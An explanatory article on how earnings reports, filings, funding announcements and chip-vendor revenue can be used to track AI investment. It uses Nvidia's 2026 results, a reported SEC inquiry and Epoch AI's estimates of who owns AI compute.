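# What earnings, financing and chip sales show about where AI investment is going

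## Which financial records track AI investment, and what does each measure?

AI investment is the money that companies and their backers put into developing and running artificial intelligence. Much of it buys computing capacity, or compute: specialized chips, the servers and networks around them, and the data centers that house and power them. No public register lists who owns these chips or what they run, so researchers use the financial records that companies write for investors, lenders and regulators. These records give amounts in dollars rather than numbers of chips. The research group Epoch AI, for instance, draws on financial reports and company disclosures for its database of AI chip sales, which it lists in *The finances of AI*.

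### From money to compute

AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are companies that train their own leading models. They get money from investors and customers, and spend much of it renting compute from clouds, which own or lease data centers and sell access to them. The largest data-center owners (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and, in some counts, Oracle) are called hyperscalers. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Clouds buy chips from vendors such as Nvidia, and also pay builders and power companies. The vendors pay memory makers and the foundries that manufacture the chips.

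The same investment appears as a smaller sum at each step down the supply chain. Epoch AI puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data center at $38 billion, and attributes 60% of the total cost of owning one to servers. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia kept about 75 cents of each dollar of revenue after the direct costs of its products, leaving 25 cents for foundries, memory makers and everything else that goes into them. A dollar of supplier revenue therefore corresponds to roughly four dollars of hardware at the price a cloud company pays. Epoch AI also estimates that memory's share of AI chip component costs has risen from 52% in early 2024 to 63%.

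Money does not always follow this route. Google designs chips, owns data centers and trains models, and when one part of Google uses another part's servers, there is no sale for outsiders to see. Some suppliers also invest in their own customers, so the money they invest can come back to them as revenue.

### The accounting terms

The terms are easier to tell apart using the example of a cloud provider that owns one AI server. The definitions of revenue, expense and depreciation below follow the *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007) from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator.

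Revenue is what the company earned from customers in a period, whether or not they have paid. If a customer uses the server in December for $10,000 and pays in February, the $10,000 counts as December revenue. An expense is a cost the company subtracts from a period's revenue, so the $1,000 of electricity used in December is a December expense. Revenue minus expenses is profit, also called earnings. The trade press sometimes confuses earnings with revenue, as in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026), where the figure is Nvidia's revenue and its profit was $65.3 billion.

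Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on things that last for years, such as the $300,000 server our small cloud buys. None of that $300,000 counts as an expense on the day of purchase. Depreciation spreads it over the server's useful life, which management estimates. With an estimate of five years, the yearly charge is $60,000. If management picks six years instead, the charge falls to $50,000 and reported profit rises by $10,000, even though the server is the same.

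A lease is a contract to use a particular asset for a set time, such as the server's room for ten years at $20,000 a year. Once the lease starts, the tenant generally puts the obligation on its balance sheet, the statement of what it owns and owes. Before then, a reader has to look for it in the notes. Nvidia (2026) listed $25 billion of data-center leases for its own use that had not yet begun in the notes to its report for the quarter to July.

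A purchase commitment is a contract to buy later. If the cloud provider agrees in 2026 to take a second $300,000 server in 2027, it has a $300,000 commitment but no capex yet, and usually nothing on the balance sheet. The seller reports such a contract as backlog, formally called remaining performance obligations, which means sales agreed but not yet delivered. A customer who signs up for three years at $120,000 a year gives the cloud provider a backlog of $360,000, which falls to $240,000 after the first year of service.

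Backlog is a reliable measure of demand for only some companies. Nvidia reported remaining performance obligations of $3.2 billion at the end of July, against revenue of $96.2 billion that quarter. The $3.2 billion covers only contracts longer than a year, so it excludes shorter chip orders and is not a sign of weak demand.

Cash flow differs from all of these in its timing. In the same quarter, Nvidia (2026) recorded a profit of $59.7 billion, but its operations brought in $24.1 billion of cash. The largest part of the difference was a $22.3 billion rise in unpaid customer bills.

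### The records and the people who write them

The annual report is the most dependable record. US public companies file it with the SEC on Form 10-K. It covers a full fiscal year of revenue, expenses, cash flows, assets and debts, and includes notes on topics such as leases and management's explanation of the results. An independent accountant audits the financial statements, and the chief executive and chief financial officer certify the report. According to the SEC's *How to Read a 10-K*, the agency does not write the report or vouch for its accuracy, but it must review each public company's financial statements at least once every three years.

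Managers would like good results, since their pay and the share price usually depend on them. The law forbids materially false statements, so I would expect

 the pressure to come out in judgment calls, such as how many years a server will last. The bigger drawback is delay. Large companies have 60 days after the year ends to file, so a server bought in January may first appear in audited accounts fourteen months later.

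Quarterly reports, on Form 10-Q, close most of that gap. The SEC requires one for each of the first three quarters, within 40 days of the quarter's end for all but the smallest companies. The figures are unaudited, though an outside accountant gives them a much lighter review. The notes can be more useful than the main statements. Nvidia's July report, for example, has a year-by-year table of what the company has agreed to buy, with a warning that it can cancel or reschedule some of the agreements. There is no 10-Q for the fourth quarter, so anyone who wants that quarter's figures from the filings has to subtract the first nine months from the annual total.

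These data may become less frequent. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies report twice a year instead of quarterly, on a new form due 40 or 45 days after the half-year ends, as described in PLI's *SEC Proposes Rules to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting* (2026). For a large company on a calendar year, a purchase made in early January would need to appear in a filing by 9 August rather than 10 May. The rule was still a proposal in late November, when Wharton professors argued in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the SEC overstates the benefits and understates the harms.

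Earnings releases usually come out first. Nvidia published its results for the quarter to 25 October on 17 November, 23 days later. A company that publishes results must also file a Form 8-K, which is used to disclose important events promptly, according to *Using Financial Statements to Evaluate Investment Opportunities* from FINRA, which oversees US brokers. The quarterly numbers in a release are unaudited, and the company chooses which ones to put at the top. It may also add "non-GAAP" figures, which depart from standard US accounting rules in ways the company chooses and has to disclose. For the July quarter, Nvidia reported a standard profit of $59.7 billion and an adjusted profit of $54.0 billion, mainly because the adjusted figure leaves out gains on shares it owns in other companies. Earlier in the year, it had also stopped excluding employees' stock pay from its adjusted figures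 and revised the past ones to match, so combining unrevised figures from old releases with newer ones would produce a false trend.

On the earnings call accompanying the release, analysts question executives, who sometimes give a breakdown or a plan that appears in no filing. These remarks are valuable but unaudited, and the executives choose what to answer. Forecasts need particular care because executives have an obvious reason to prefer ones they can beat. In August, Nvidia forecast revenue of $108.0 billion for the next quarter, give or take 2%. Actual revenue was $115.8 billion, 7% above the midpoint, though one quarter isn't enough to show that Nvidia regularly forecasts low.

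A private company files none of these reports in the US until it prepares to sell shares to the public. It then files a prospectus on Form S-1, which can include several years of audited accounts and unaudited accounts for more recent months. A prospectus tends to combine a sales pitch with a long list of risks, because the company wants a high price for its shares but is liable for misleading investors. The first version is a draft. On the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, the share price and number of shares are blank, and the company warns that the information "is not complete and may be changed."

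Funding announcements measure promised capital. They often appear on the day a deal is signed or even earlier, and nobody audits them. A headline total can combine cash already received with money that depends on later targets, so the conditions matter more than the total. Companies also have an incentive to quote the largest number, because it impresses customers, recruits and future investors. Nvidia's August release included partnerships with six financial firms to raise over $500 billion of outside capital for AI infrastructure, but "over time, subject to definitive agreements." This is a statement of intent and should not be counted as $500 billion of investment.

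Leaked accounts are the hardest records to assess. They may be the only source on a private developer's costs, but even when they are genuine, readers often can't tell whether the figures come from final accounts, an internal draft or an investor presentation. Whoever leaked them also chose what to leave out, and the figures may be anywhere from weeks to more than a year old. Leaks and announcements often use annualized revenue, which is usually one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. A fast-growing company that took in $1 billion last month can report $12 billion in annualized revenue even if it took in only $6 billion over the past twelve months.

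### Fiscal quarters

Companies choose when their financial year ends, so two reports for a "third quarter" may cover different months. Nvidia's year ends on the last Sunday in January and is numbered by the year in which it ends. Its third quarter of fiscal 2027 ran from 27 July to 25 October 2026, and only 66 of those 91 days fell in the third calendar quarter. A chip sold on 10 October counts toward Nvidia's third quarter, but a cloud company that uses the calendar year records the purchase in its fourth. Microsoft's quarters match calendar quarters but have different numbers, because its year starts in July. Oracle's year ends in May, so its quarters don't match calendar quarters.

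Data sites have to fit these periods into a common calendar, which can produce odd labels. OpenCapital, a site that republishes company filings, labels Nvidia's quarter to 26 July as the third calendar quarter of 2026, although 65 of its 91 days fell in the second.

Quarters can also differ in length. Nvidia's fiscal 2027 has 53 weeks, so its fourth quarter will last 14 weeks instead of 13, according to Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the April quarter. TechPowerUp reported that the company expects revenue of about $130 billion in the fourth quarter, 12% more than in the third, but revenue per week would rise only 4%.

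### One purchase, counted several times

In a hypothetical example, a developer agrees to rent chips from a cloud provider for five years at $3 billion a year, under a service contract rather than a lease. The provider buys the chips for $10 billion, pays two months after delivery, and depreciates them evenly to zero over five years.

| Date | Company | Entry in its records | Total amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
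| 1 October 2026 | Developer | Purchase commitment | $15 billion |
| 1 October 2026 | Cloud | Backlog | $15 billion |
| 15 December 2026 | Chip vendor | Revenue, on delivery | $10 billion |
| 15 February 2027 | Cloud | Capex, when it pays | $10 billion |
| April 2027 to March 2032 | Cloud | Depreciation, $2 billion a year | $10 billion |
| April 2027 to March 2032 | Cloud | Revenue, $3 billion a year | $15 billion |
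| April 2027 to March 2032 | Developer | Expense, $3 billion a year | $15 billion |

Adding up the last five rows gives $60 billion of apparent AI spending from one $10 billion purchase. Including the commitment and the backlog raises the total to $90 billion. The vendor's revenue and the cloud's capex are the same payment, recorded by the seller and the buyer. Depreciation is that payment spread over five years. The developer's expense is the cloud's revenue. If the developer raised $3 billion from investors to cover its first year of rent, adding the funding round would count that money once more.

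Timing is another problem. In calendar 2027, the cloud company reports $10 billion of capex, $1.5 billion of depreciation and $2.25 billion of revenue, and the developer reports $2.25 billion of expense. These entries total $16 billion, although none of the chips were delivered that year.

A researcher can get a consistent total by counting only what each company keeps after paying its suppliers. Suppose the vendor paid foundries and memory makers $2.5 billion for the chips. These suppliers then keep $2.5 billion, the vendor $7.5 billion and the cloud $5 billion, from which it must still pay for power, buildings, staff and interest. These amounts add up to $15 billion, exactly what the developer paid over the five years. Few companies disclose enough to do this for a single deal, so in practice a researcher measures spending at only one point in the chain. Vendor revenue or cloud capex measures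 new hardware, and developers' compute expense measures the computing they use.

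## What does chip-vendor revenue show about who is buying AI chips?

Vendor revenue is the most direct financial record of AI chip sales. Nvidia, the largest AI chip company, had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026. Data centers accounted for $107.6 billion, up 110% from a year earlier. The other $8.2 billion came from what the company calls Edge Computing, which includes PCs, workstations, cars and robots.

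"Data center" revenue includes more than processors. Nvidia increasingly sells whole racks with memory and networking built in, so only part of the $107.6 billion spent on AI systems was for the chips themselves.

### Hyperscalers and everyone else

Since the quarter ending in April 2026, Nvidia has split its data-center revenue into two groups. Hyperscale covers the large cloud companies. AI Clouds, Industrial and Enterprise (ACIE) covers neoclouds, businesses that run their own servers, and government-sponsored "sovereign" projects. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia adopted the split to distinguish the big clouds from other buyers.

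In the October quarter, Nvidia's data-center revenue included $60.1 billion from hyperscalers and $47.5 billion from ACIE, the latter up 195% in a year. These figures come from secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the 8-K that Nvidia filed with its results. They add up to the data-center total in Nvidia's own release.

| Quarter ending | Hyperscale ($ billion) | ACIE ($ billion) | Hyperscale share |
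| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | 22.3 | 16.9 | 57% |
| July 2025 | 24.2 | 16.9 | 59% |
| October 2025 (implied) | 35.1 | 16.1 | 69% |
| April 2026 | 43.1 | 32.2 | 57% |
| July 2026 | 48.7 | 40.3 | 55% |
| October 2026 | 60.1 | 47.5 | 56% |

The April and July rows come from Nvidia's July 10-Q, some by subtraction. The October 2025 row is approximate because it's calculated from the growth rates in the latest results. The table omits the quarter ending January 2026.

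The 195% increase is real, but it looks larger because ACIE revenue was flat for most of 2025 and the October 2025 quarter was the lowest of the three. Quarterly ACIE growth slowed from 25% in July 2026 to 18% in October 2026, while hyperscale growth rose from 13% to 23%. Smaller buyers therefore gained a lot of share between late 2025 and mid-2026, and hyperscalers then regained a little of it.

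Executives' remarks can be less precise than company filings. In August, Nvidia's finance chief said that about half of its data center business came from customers other than hyperscalers (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from...*), but the share in the filing from the same week was 45%.

By this split, a handful of companies account for more than half of the largest pool of AI hardware spending. If five hyperscalers made up the whole group, they would have spent an average of $12 billion each in three months. Nvidia doesn't publish how much each company spent.

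### Buyers who rent the chips out

The split sorts chips by buyer, and the buyer is often not the user. Suppose a neocloud buys $6 billion of Nvidia systems and rents them all to Microsoft, which uses them to serve OpenAI. Nvidia would record the $6 billion as ACIE revenue, with none attributed to Microsoft or OpenAI.

In explaining ACIE's growth in the July quarter, Nvidia listed demand from AI startups, enterprises and governments, "as well as hyperscalers utilizing AI clouds," but gave no amount. Because they use these clouds, hyperscalers control more Nvidia computing than their 56% share of purchases suggests. But they also rent much of their own capacity to other companies, so the 56% probably overstates what they use themselves.

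AI developers are even harder to identify from Nvidia's revenue. In the same filing, Nvidia estimated that "one AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI describes itself in those words, so it is very likely the company, but "meaningful" could mean 5% or 25%. In Nvidia's August release, Jensen Huang, then chief executive, claimed that a year earlier "one lab alone was driving the buildout" and that several labs now were. If he was right, demand in 2025 was far more concentrated than any list of Nvidia's customers would suggest, but the revenue split can't be used to check his claim.

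There are two more reasons for caution about ACIE. Nvidia has agreed to rent capacity from some of the neoclouds that buy its systems, so not all of the growth reflects outside demand. Nvidia also moved one unnamed company from ACIE to Hyperscale during the July quarter because the company's business model had changed, and revised the earlier figures to match. Comparing the original April figures with the July ones would make this reclassification look like a change in demand.

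### Customers above 10%

US accounting rules require a company to disclose when a single customer brings in 10% or more of its revenue, and how much, but the company can withhold the customer's name. In mid-2025, Nvidia identified two such customers only as "Customer A" and "Customer B". Fortune (2025) reported that they made up 23% and 16% of Nvidia's quarterly revenue, compared with 14% and 11% for the customers with those labels a year earlier, who may not have been the same two companies.

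In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia had only one direct customer above the 10% threshold, at 16% of revenue. The apparent large drop in concentration does not reflect smaller purchases, because 16% of the larger total is $15.4 billion, while 23% of the 2025 total was $10.8 billion. The threshold also rises with revenue, so in the October quarter a company could have bought $11.5 billion of Nvidia's products without reaching 10%.

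A more basic problem is that the "customer" may be a server maker. Nvidia calls any company that buys from it a "direct customer." That includes cloud companies and AI developers, but also distributors and manufacturers such as Foxconn that build the chips into servers. A cloud company that buys those servers is an "indirect customer." Nvidia estimates indirect sales from purchase orders, product specifications and its own sales data. It discloses that some indirect customers each account for 10% or more of revenue, but not their names, their number or their exact shares. The hyperscale split presumably relies on similar estimates when cloud companies buy through server makers.

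The July filing shows how misleading figures on direct customers can be. Over the six months to July, three direct customers accounted for 16%, 15% and 13% of revenue, or about $78 billion together. Only one customer was above 10% in the second quarter of that period, so the three can have made up at most about 36% of that quarter's revenue. To reach their six-month share, they must have made up roughly half or more of the previous quarter's revenue.

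Did three huge buyers suddenly cut back? Probably not. Nvidia also sorts revenue by where its direct customers have their headquarters, and this table points to a duller explanation:

| Headquarters of direct customer | Quarter to April 2026 | Quarter to July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | $63.8 billion | $60.1 billion |
| Taiwan | $12.0 billion | $27.0 billion |

Hyperscale revenue rose 13% between the same two quarters. Taiwan has many of the large server makers but no hyperscalers, so most likely more orders went through server makers while the final buyers stayed much the same.

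The geographic table is an equally poor guide to where the chips end up. Direct customers with headquarters outside the United States, Taiwan and China accounted for $1.3 billion of revenue in the July quarter. In its release for that quarter, Nvidia promoted national AI projects in Japan and South Korea and 35 new supercomputers across Europe. Much of the hardware for these projects will presumably reach its owners through American or Taiwanese companies.

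### Google's chips and the other vendors

Nvidia's accounts leave out the AI chips that its customers design for themselves. The most important are Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Google has long developed them with Broadcom, a US chip company that helps prepare the designs for manufacturing, arranges production and sells Google the finished chips. These purchases therefore count as AI revenue for Broadcom and capital expenditure for Google.

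Someone who tracked only Nvidia's sales would underestimate how much AI hardware Google buys. Broadcom's AI revenue helps fill the gap, but it combines revenue from Google's TPUs with revenue from networking chips and custom processors for other companies. Outsiders mostly learn who those companies are from partnership announcements and executives' comments on earnings calls.

AMD, Nvidia's main rival in graphics processors, reports sales of AI chips together with sales of the ordinary processors found in almost every server, so a good quarter for its data-center segment could come from either. Like Broadcom, AMD identifies its big AI customers mainly by announcing deals with them.

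Revenue from companies further up the supply chain reveals less about who is buying AI chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, manufactures advanced chips for designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, so its revenue can show that demand for advanced chips is rising but not which cloud company is behind it. Its "high-performance computing" category also includes chips for personal computers. SK Hynix, a large South Korean memory maker, sells the stacks of fast memory that sit beside AI processors, as well as memory for phones and PCs. Its customers for AI memory are also chip designers, so its revenue doesn't show whose data centers the memory ends up in.

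A total for AI chip sales can reasonably include Broadcom's and AMD's AI revenue alongside Nvidia's, excluding unrelated products. Adding TSMC's and SK Hynix's revenue would double-count, because Nvidia's prices already include what it paid them. Their revenue is more useful as an early signal, since they deliver before Nvidia does. In the July quarter, Nvidia sold products that had cost it $24.1 billion, and its inventories grew by $5.8 billion. It therefore took on roughly $30 billion of product costs, about a fifth of them for goods it had yet to sell.

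### Why revenue is a poor measure of compute

A 110% rise in Nvidia's revenue does not necessarily mean it sold 110% more computing power. Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, points out that Nvidia gave neither a shipment count nor an average price for its new Vera Rubin racks, so there is no simple way to estimate from revenue how many it sold. The company also does not separate sales for training from sales for inference.

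Margins are one source of error. Between the July quarters of 2025 and 2026, Nvidia's revenue rose 106% but its cost of revenue only 87%. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after those costs, rose from 72.4% to 75.0%, so customers were paying about 10% more for each dollar of Nvidia's costs. Nvidia attributed the higher margin to a better mix of products from Blackwell Ultra, its main chip generation at the time.

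The gap would reverse in the quarter to January 2027, for which secwatch.observer lists a forecast gross margin of 71% to 72%. At the midpoint of that range, costs would grow about 27% from the October quarter, while revenue would grow 12%.

Costs aren't a reliable measure of compute either. When memory prices rise, the same rack costs more to build but computes no faster. Nvidia's costs in early 2025 also included a $4.5 billion charge that delivered no computing power, for excess inventory and purchase obligations on the H20, a chip for the Chinese market.

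Nvidia's data-center revenue can grow faster than its processor sales because it includes networking. Eberly's *NVIDIA Continues Maximizing on AI Datacenter Growth and Infrastructure Demand* reports that data-center revenue rose 66% from a year earlier in the October quarter of 2025, while sales of compute products rose 56% and networking sales more than doubled. The total therefore overstated the growth in processor sales by ten percentage points. Thousands of chips need networking to train one model together, but spending on it adds no processors. The revenue table in Nvidia's July 2026 filing divides data-center sales by type of customer and doesn't list networking separately, so it can't be used to make the same comparison.

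The largest distortion is probably in the opposite direction, because each new generation of chips tends to do more work per dollar. As a hypothetical example, if a new rack cost twice as much as the old one and did four times the work, a vendor with flat revenue would be delivering twice the compute. Revenue is therefore likely to understate growth in compute over several years. From one quarter to the next, it could overstate or understate that growth, particularly now that Nvidia is shipping both Blackwell and Rubin systems.

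Revenue is also an imperfect measure of demand. On its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) in August, Nvidia forecast growth of about 70% for its next fiscal year and called this "a supply-constrained outlook." When a vendor can't fill every order, its sales depend partly on how much it can make and which customers it serves first. The hyperscalers' bigger share in October might mean that they wanted more chips or that Nvidia allocated more to them, and I don't think the accounts show which.

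### The SEC investigation

On 17 November, the day Nvidia published its October-quarter results, the Wall Street Journal reported that the SEC was conducting a civil investigation of the company. Three days later, Reuters cited two people briefed on the matter who said enforcement staff were looking at potential accounting issues. The New York Times confirmed the investigation through its own sources, one of whom said it was at an early stage and might not lead to charges. Dina (2026), in *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008*, collects these reports and adds that the SEC declined to comment to Reuters and that Nvidia did not respond to Reuters or the Times.

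Three major news organizations report an SEC investigation, but their evidence comes from anonymous sources. Neither Reuters nor the Times could say which accounting issues the SEC is examining. Reuters noted that investigations are not evidence of wrongdoing and that many end without enforcement action.

Much of the speculation concerns Nvidia's geographic breakdown of revenue. Nvidia used to sort revenue by customers' billing addresses but switched last year to the location of their headquarters, which removed Singapore from the breakdown. Revenue booked through Singapore had reached $104 billion by then, according to a Financial Times report that Dina cites. The change drew attention because US authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company, over alleged shipments of restricted chips to China. *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (The New Indian Express,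 2026), an AFP report, says it is unclear whether the SEC's investigation is related to the change.

Moving sales from one country's line to another would not change total revenue or the split between hyperscalers and other buyers. It would matter to anyone using the country table to work out where chips went, but the table was already a poor guide to that.

Questions about financing could matter more. Slashdot's *Nvidia's Accounting Practices Now Being Investigated by America's SEC* (2026) quotes Reuters on investors' growing concern about deals in which chipmakers help customers pay for their chips. The SEC's enforcement chief, David Woodcock, had told Reuters in October that the agency was examining whether AI companies' disclosures fully informed investors about risks. If regulators found that Nvidia had recorded some of those sales too early, or should not have recorded them as sales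 at all, its revenue figures would have to change, and the ACIE figures would be the first to check. The published reports don't establish that the SEC suspects this.

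## Who owns the chips that were sold, and who uses them?

Epoch AI has the most detailed public estimates of who owns and uses the world's AI chips. It uses vendors' revenue to estimate how many chips they sold, divides those chips among owners, and then estimates how much computing each leading developer uses.

Ownership here loosely means control, and rented chips count as the cloud company's, not the customer's. Outside investors own part of Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis, but Epoch AI assigns all the chips there to xAI, the developer that runs it. The estimates therefore won't match companies' balance sheets.

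### H100-equivalents

A million old chips and a million new ones can differ several-fold in computing power, so the estimates need a common unit. The H100-equivalent (H100e) uses Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023 and 2024:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)

An 8-bit operation is a calculation on numbers stored in a low-precision format that AI models often use. The H100 can do at most 1,979 trillion of these per second. Google's TPU v7 can do about 2.3 times as many, so Epoch AI (2026) counts a million of them as 2.3 million H100e. For chips that can't do 8-bit arithmetic, it uses their 16-bit speed.

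H100e measures theoretical peak speed. Real performance also depends on memory, software and the links between chips, especially in inference, where moving data is often the bottleneck. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which lists its research up to November 2026, includes an estimate that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. H100e is therefore better for comparing training capacity than for comparing how many customers a company could serve.

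### Step one: from revenue to chips

For Nvidia, the calculation starts with the part of data-center revenue that comes from compute products rather than networking:

chips sold = compute revenue × hardware's share × the chip model's share ÷ average price

Epoch AI assumes that 95% to 99% of compute revenue comes from hardware and the rest from software and cloud services. It uses executives' remarks on earnings calls to split the hardware revenue between chip models, and takes prices from press reports and analysts. It uses a price range of $38,000 to $49,000 for the B300, which Nvidia launched in 2025.

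Google's TPUs need an extra step because Google doesn't publish what it pays for them. Broadcom, which supplies them, had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2025 fiscal year. About 65% of that, or $13 billion, came from custom processors, and Google probably accounted for around $12 billion. To find a price, Epoch AI adds up the cost of a TPU's parts and allows for Broadcom's profit:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

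A TPU v7 costs roughly $5,000 to make, so a 60% margin gives a price of $12,500, close to the published median of $12,000. Plausible margins run from 50% to 65%, which would put the price between $10,000 and $14,300. The same money would buy 30% fewer chips at the top of that price range than at the bottom.

Amazon designs its own Trainium chips, and no single vendor's revenue shows how many there are. The main evidence for the number is Amazon's February 2026 statement that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed."

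The table uses prices and conversion rates from the January 2026 version of Epoch AI's sales data. The last column is the price divided by the conversion rate.

| Chip | Estimated price | H100e per chip | Price per H100e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H100 | $25,000 | 1.00 | $25,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | $43,000 | 2.53 | $17,000 |
| Google TPU v6e | $4,100 | 0.93 | $4,400 |
| Google TPU v7 | $11,700 | 2.33 | $5,000 |
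| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.67 | $5,900 |

On these figures, Google pays less than a third as much per unit of computing power for its own chips, called TPUs, as Nvidia's customers pay for B300s. The true gap is probably smaller, since the TPU prices leave out networking and the Nvidia prices may include some server parts. Still, ranking companies by chip spending would give quite a different order from ranking them by computing power.

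Nvidia's sales disclosures provide a check on the chip counts. Jensen Huang said that by October 2025 the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips, both excluding China. (His slide showed 6 million Blackwells because he counted each chip's two processors separately.) The model in Epoch AI's documentation gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Since a Blackwell counts for about 2.5 H100e, Huang's numbers would mean the model undercounts the total by roughly 0.9 million H100e.

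The close match for Hopper is weaker evidence than it looks. When Epoch AI fixed a bug in its code in January 2026, its Hopper count rose above Nvidia's figure. Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions slightly, which offset most of the increase. Its changelog also lists two larger revisions. In January, after experts advised that Google had moved to newer TPUs sooner than assumed, Epoch AI raised its estimate of TPU computing power by 36% but its chip count by only 5%. In March, it cut its Trainium2 estimate from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million because of a disclosure by Amazon. The older estimate was based on the size of the data centers Amazon had built for Anthropic and guesses about what share of all Trainium2 chips they held.

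### Step two: from chips to owners

TPUs and Trainium chips are easy to assign to an owner, at least up to the end of 2025, because Google and Amazon kept them and rented them out. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because, before it began to report hyperscale revenue separately in 2026, Nvidia disclosed only that large cloud companies made up about half of its data-center revenue.

To divide that half between companies, Epoch AI starts from two outside estimates. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft, 9.3% to Meta, 7.5% to Amazon and 5.6% to Google's parent, Alphabet. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 chips in 2024 and Meta bought 224,000. Epoch AI averages the two estimates and converts them to shares of data-center revenue, which gives about 21% for Microsoft, 11% for Meta and 8% each for Amazon and Google.

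These estimates mostly describe 2024, so they need adjusting for 2025. Nvidia's remarks implied that the cloud companies' share had grown. Meta's capital expenditure had also risen quickly. If its share had stayed at 11%, Nvidia products would have made up a shrinking part of that spending, which seems unlikely during an AI boom. The adjusted shares for 2025 are 21% for Microsoft, about 13% for Meta, about 9% each for Amazon and Google, and 7% to 8% for Oracle.

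The capex check is rough. A separate Epoch AI estimate of Nvidia purchases, made directly from capex, gave 18% for Microsoft and 11% for Meta, so it doesn't support the increase for Meta. The total is better supported, because the five shares add up to about 60% and the split that Nvidia has since published puts hyperscalers at about 62% of data-center revenue over the three quarters to October 2025.

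There is one more correction, because hyperscalers pay less per chip. Suppose they buy a share *h* of all chips at a discount *d*, and everyone else pays a full price *P*. The average price is then *P* × (1 − *hd*), while hyperscalers pay *P* × (1 − *d*). Each dollar buys them more chips than the average price implies, by a factor of

(1 − *hd*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

With *h* at 50% and *d* between 5% and 10%, the factor is 1.03 to 1.06.

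Some owners disclose enough for Epoch AI to estimate their chips without using revenue shares. CoreWeave published its number of chips for 2022 to 2024 and its power capacity for each quarter of 2025, which together give an estimate of about 850,000 H100e at the end of 2025. For xAI, Epoch AI uses the capacity of its data centers, about 550,000 H100e. The model assigns most of AMD's chips to Meta and Microsoft, but the customer shares come from a single Omdia estimate for 2024.

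### A worked example

How many H100e did Microsoft get from Nvidia's B300 sales in the third quarter of 2025? The Epoch AI data show 541,067 chips at $43,000 each, which implies revenue of $23.3 billion. With a 21% share for Microsoft and a discount factor of 1.04, the calculation is:

$23.3 billion ÷ $43,000 × 2.53 × 21% × 1.04 ≈ 299,000 H100e

In the next table, revenue is fixed and the other inputs vary. The prices are the ends of the published range, and the 18% share comes from the direct capex estimate.

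| Price per chip | Microsoft's share | Microsoft's H100e |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $43,000 | 21% | 299,000 |
| $38,000 | 21% | 338,000 |
| $49,000 | 21% | 262,000 |
| $43,000 | 18% | 256,000 |
| $49,000 | 18% | 225,000 |

An error of three percentage points in a customer's share matters about as much as a $6,000 error in the price. The share error credits one owner with another's chips, while the price error changes every Nvidia customer's total by the same proportion, so Microsoft would still be ahead of Meta. The price error would affect how Google compares with Microsoft, though, because most of Google's chips are TPUs.

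The full model runs this kind of calculation for every chip and quarter using Monte Carlo sampling. A computer picks a random value for each uncertain input from its range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The median is the middle result, and the 90% range leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. Epoch AI warns that two companies' ranges can overlap even when their order is fairly certain, because if Nvidia sold more chips than estimated, both companies probably have more.

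The ranges are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them. The January TPU revision, for instance, came from replacing an assumption about when Google changed chips.

### Five companies own most AI compute

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024, according to Epoch AI. That is well above their roughly 60% share of Nvidia's chips, mainly because Google and Amazon also own the TPUs and Trainium chips. TPU growth probably also explains much of the increase, since Google's stock of them roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's AI compute about tripled.

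Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reported in April that Google was the largest owner of AI chips, with about 5 million H100 equivalents (H100e), a quarter of the world total. TPUs made up almost 4 million of that, with a 90% range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were the next largest owners. Meta had about 2.3 million H100e, a fifth of it from AMD.

Neoclouds probably own most of the Nvidia chips that don't belong to hyperscalers, xAI or Chinese companies. "Sovereign AI" projects, which governments promote but companies mostly own, made up around 15% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2025. Many of these companies are neoclouds, so adding the two groups together would count some chips twice.

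A newsletter from Epoch AI puts the same five companies' share lower, at "about two-thirds" of compute, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. The most likely explanation is loose rounding, since the newsletter refers readers to a fuller analysis of the same data, although 71% would more naturally round to 70%. A larger world total could also explain the difference. Epoch AI thinks the chip families missing from its data could make up as much as 10% of the world's stock, and adding 5% to the total would turn 71% and 63% into roughly 67% and 60%. But the newsletter mentions no such adjustment. The 71% figure is better to use because it has a stated date, method and list of chips.

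### How fast the total is growing

Epoch AI's two growth figures measure different quantities over different periods. It estimates that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, doubling every seven months, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1 times. In October 2026, it reported that newly sold capacity had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

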